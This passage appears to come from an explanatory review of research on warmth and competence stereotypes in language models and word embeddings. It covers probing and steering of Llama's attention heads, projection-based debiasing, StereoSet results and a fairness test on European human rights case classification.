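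With reasoning prompts, five of the models also ranked the groups similarly, with average correlations of .92 for warmth and .97 for competence. The 98 groups include doctors and criminals, which almost any model would place far apart, so the correlations could be this high even if the models ranked ethnic groups differently. Wu and colleagues don't publish a warmth ranking of ethnic groups. Their examples for the four quadrants are mostly occupations, such as teachers among the warm and competent groups and lawyers among the cold and competent ones.

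### Reading warmth from attention heads

The researchers then looked for these scores inside Llama 3.3 70B by training a linear probe on each of its attention heads, the parts of a layer that combine information from different words. Each probe received the activations for a group's name and predicted the group's score. For the best heads, the predicted and actual scores correlated at .83 for warmth and .90 for competence. Across the top 1% of heads, the correlations averaged .73 for warmth and .79 for competence.

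These figures are high, but they come from searching through thousands of heads, some of which would do well by luck. The probes also had only 98 groups to learn from. Each head in this model produces 128 activations, so an unrestricted probe could match any 98 scores perfectly, even random ones. Wu and colleagues used a form of regression that discourages this by penalising large weights, but they don't describe testing the probes on groups left out of training.

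Their next test is more convincing. They applied the same probes to sentences such as "The person is known as friendly by others", using words that other researchers had rated for warmth and competence. The average gap between the 25 warmest and 25 coldest words was 0.081, nearly as large as the gap between the ten warmest and ten coldest groups (0.087). A probe that had memorised the groups would not separate the words this way. The competence probes transferred less well, with a gap of 0.038 for words and 0.125 for groups. General pleasantness could still explain some of the warmth result, because most warm words are also pleasant.

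### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes. Wu and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations of the heads that best predicted warmth:

new activations = old activations + strength × probe weights

A positive strength should make the text warmer and a negative one colder. When the model described a chief executive meeting a stranger, a strength of -50 produced a guarded character, and +50 produced a friendly one who offered help.

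In a larger test, the model wrote reviews of professors of different races and genders at steering strengths of -30, 0 and 30. A separate classifier scored the reviews for communality (language about caring and cooperation), which the researchers treat as a proxy for warmth. On average, positive steering raised the score by 29 points and negative steering lowered it by 17. The table averages the published scores for men and women of each race.

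| Professor | Strength -30 | No steering | Strength 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 39.4 | 61.8 | 91.4 |
| Black | 41.4 | 60.9 | 80.3 |
| Hispanic | 44.0 | 52.8 | 84.1 |
| Asian | 38.0 | 56.7 | 90.1 |

Steering towards warmth didn't make the groups more equal. White and Black professors had almost the same score without steering, but White professors scored 11 points higher at a strength of 30. Negative steering also failed for Hispanic men, whose score rose by about 8 points. The paper gives neither the number of reviews nor a margin of error for each group, so some of these differences may be noise. Even so, they are a reason to be cautious about using the same adjustment for everyone to correct a stereotype.

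### Whether a model uses what a probe reads

A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to tell warm from cold, but the model may not use that information when it writes. For example, a probe could probably detect whether a message contains a semicolon, even though a semicolon has little effect on most answers.

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) gives a model a question followed by either the factual answer or a stereotyped one, averages the activations over the whole text, and trains a probe to tell the two versions apart. Because the text already includes the answer, the probe can succeed without showing which answer the model would have chosen.

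Deas and McKeown tested whether the probes' warmth scores were linked to the models' behaviour in 2,000 real conversations. Messages that the probes scored as warmer got better replies from all three models, as judged by a larger Llama model, even after the analysis controlled for message and reply length. In OLMo 2, replies to "warm" messages averaged 7.81 on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.37 for "cold" ones. But polite users may also ask clearer or easier questions, which would improve the replies even if the model made no use of warmth.

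Steering is stronger evidence because it changes the activations directly. If the reviews become warmer and nothing else has changed, the change in activations is the cause, so the direction can influence the text. This doesn't show that the direction produces the model's ordinary judgements, because steering may push activations well beyond their usual range. The researchers also don't report steering the same heads in a random direction or towards general praise, so the effect may not be specific to warmth.

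Neither study ran a more direct test, which would start from a difference between two ethnic groups in a model's ordinary output. Researchers could replace the warmth part of one group's activations with the other's, leave the rest unchanged, and measure how much of the difference disappears.

### Removing warmth and competence from embeddings

Attempts to reduce bias come closer to that test, because they remove a direction and then measure what changes. Most older methods remove a direction for one kind of group, such as the direction from "man" to "woman", and need a new word list for every other kind. In *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model*, Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) proposed removing the warmth and competence directions instead. If stereotypes of all groups vary along these two dimensions, one procedure should reduce many biases.

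They used 15 pairs of opposites for each dimension, such as "sociable" and "unsociable", to find the directions. In the simplest method, full projection, they subtracted each word's position along a direction:

new embedding = old embedding - (dot product with the direction) × direction

If a word scores 0.3 on warmth, the formula subtracts 0.3 times the warmth direction, leaving a score of 0. A second method, partial projection, aims to change words less when warmth is part of their meaning, so that "friendly", for example, stays warm.

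To measure racial bias, the researchers ranked occupations by how close they were to typically White names, ranked them again for typically Black names, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean race made no difference to the order. The table also shows results for gender and age.

| Method | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | .69 | .83 | .30 |
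| Full projection, group's own words | .70 | .82 | .60 |
| Full projection, warmth and competence | .74 | .83 | .34 |
| Partial projection, group's own words | .99 | .99 | .96 |
| Partial projection, warmth and competence | .96 | .97 | .95 |

Omrani and colleagues conclude that removing warmth and competence works about as well as treating each group separately. For race, this holds for both methods, but full projection hardly helped in either form. Removing warmth and competence completely raised the correlation only from .69 to .74, so most of the racial difference in occupations seems to lie elsewhere in the embeddings.

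Partial projection's much better result is surprising, since it is the gentler method, but its formula may explain it. Besides adjusting the direction, the formula adds the same vector to every word, an average of the words used to define the direction. Both rankings then depend partly on how close each occupation is to this vector, which could make them agree without removing any racial association. Repeating the procedure with unrelated word pairs would show how much of the improvement comes from warmth and competence.

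The embeddings also did worse on a standard test of analogies (such as "king is to queen as man is to woman"). Accuracy fell from 39% to 29% after partial projection with warmth and competence, to 31% after removing gender alone, and to 25% after removing gender, race and age separately. Using warmth and competence therefore preserves more accuracy only when researchers want to reduce bias about several kinds of group.

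Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, extended the approach to combinations of race and gender by adding or joining the embeddings of two identity words. They found a similar trade-off, in which the methods that best preserved relations between words tended to help less with analogies.

### From embeddings to language models

These experiments used embeddings that give each word one fixed list of numbers. Omrani, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues also applied the idea to language models in *Social-Group-Agnostic Bias Mitigation via the Stereotype Content Model* (2023), and again reported results comparable to those of group-specific methods.

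Another version, *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model* (2022), trains a model to remove the warmth and competence dimensions from words for groups while keeping them in words such as "friendly". It always assumes that the model represents the minority group as cold and incompetent, which doesn't fit the American stereotype of Asians and Jews.

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025) investigated why a method that names no groups can reduce bias against several groups. They trained BERT, an older language model from Google, to weaken the links between warmth and competence words and supposedly neutral words such as "nurse" and "CEO". Many of these supposedly neutral words carry stereotypes about more than one group. "CEO", for instance, suggests a White man, so making the word more neutral can reduce both racial and gender bias.

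They tested the model on StereoSet, a collection of sentences about gender, race, religion and occupation. An unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped sentence 50% of the time. The overall figure fell from 58.8% to 55.6%, which removes more than a third of the excess over 50%. The model's language score, which measures how often it chooses meaningful sentences over nonsense, hardly changed (84.4 to 84.3 out of 100). A method that targeted gender words reduced the bias further, to 54.0%, but lowered the language score to 79.3. The paper doesn't report race separately, so the improvement may be smaller or larger for ethnic stereotypes.

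### A test on human rights cases

El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, tried a related method on a practical task. They trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights each of 11,000 cases concerned. During training they added a penalty based on 38 pairs of opposite warmth and competence words:

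penalty for a pair = the larger of 0 and (similarity + 0.5)

If the embeddings of "honest" and "dishonest" have a similarity of 0.6, the penalty is 1.1. The penalty reaches zero only when the similarity falls to -0.5, so training pushes the embeddings of opposite words apart.

The researchers compared cases that mentioned an ethnic or minority group, such as Roma, Kurds or refugees, with cases that didn't. The table gives averages over five training runs. The first measure is the gap between the two sets in how often the model predicted a violation. The second is the gap in correctly predicted violations or the gap in false alarms, whichever is larger. For both measures, zero means no disparity.

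| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in predicted violations | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| Gap in errors | 0.185 | 0.203 |
| Accuracy (macro F1, out of 1) | 0.670 | 0.656 |

Neither gap improved reliably. Accuracy fell in four of the five runs, but by no more than the normal variation between runs. The penalty made explanations of the model's predictions less faithful, meaning that the words an explanation tool picked out as most important became worse at reproducing the prediction on their own. When El Kacemi and colleagues shuffled the word pairs so that they were no longer opposites, the results were much the same, so the effect on explanations was not specific to warmth or competence.

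This is weak evidence against removing warmth and competence, because the penalty doesn't remove them. It pushes "honest" away from "dishonest", which sharpens the contrast between them and can leave any link between "Roma" and "dishonest" in place. A warmth stereotype may also have little effect on this task, since the model predicts which rights a case concerns, not the applicant's character. Cases that mention refugees or Roma may also involve different violations from other cases, so a gap in predictions isn't necessarily bias.
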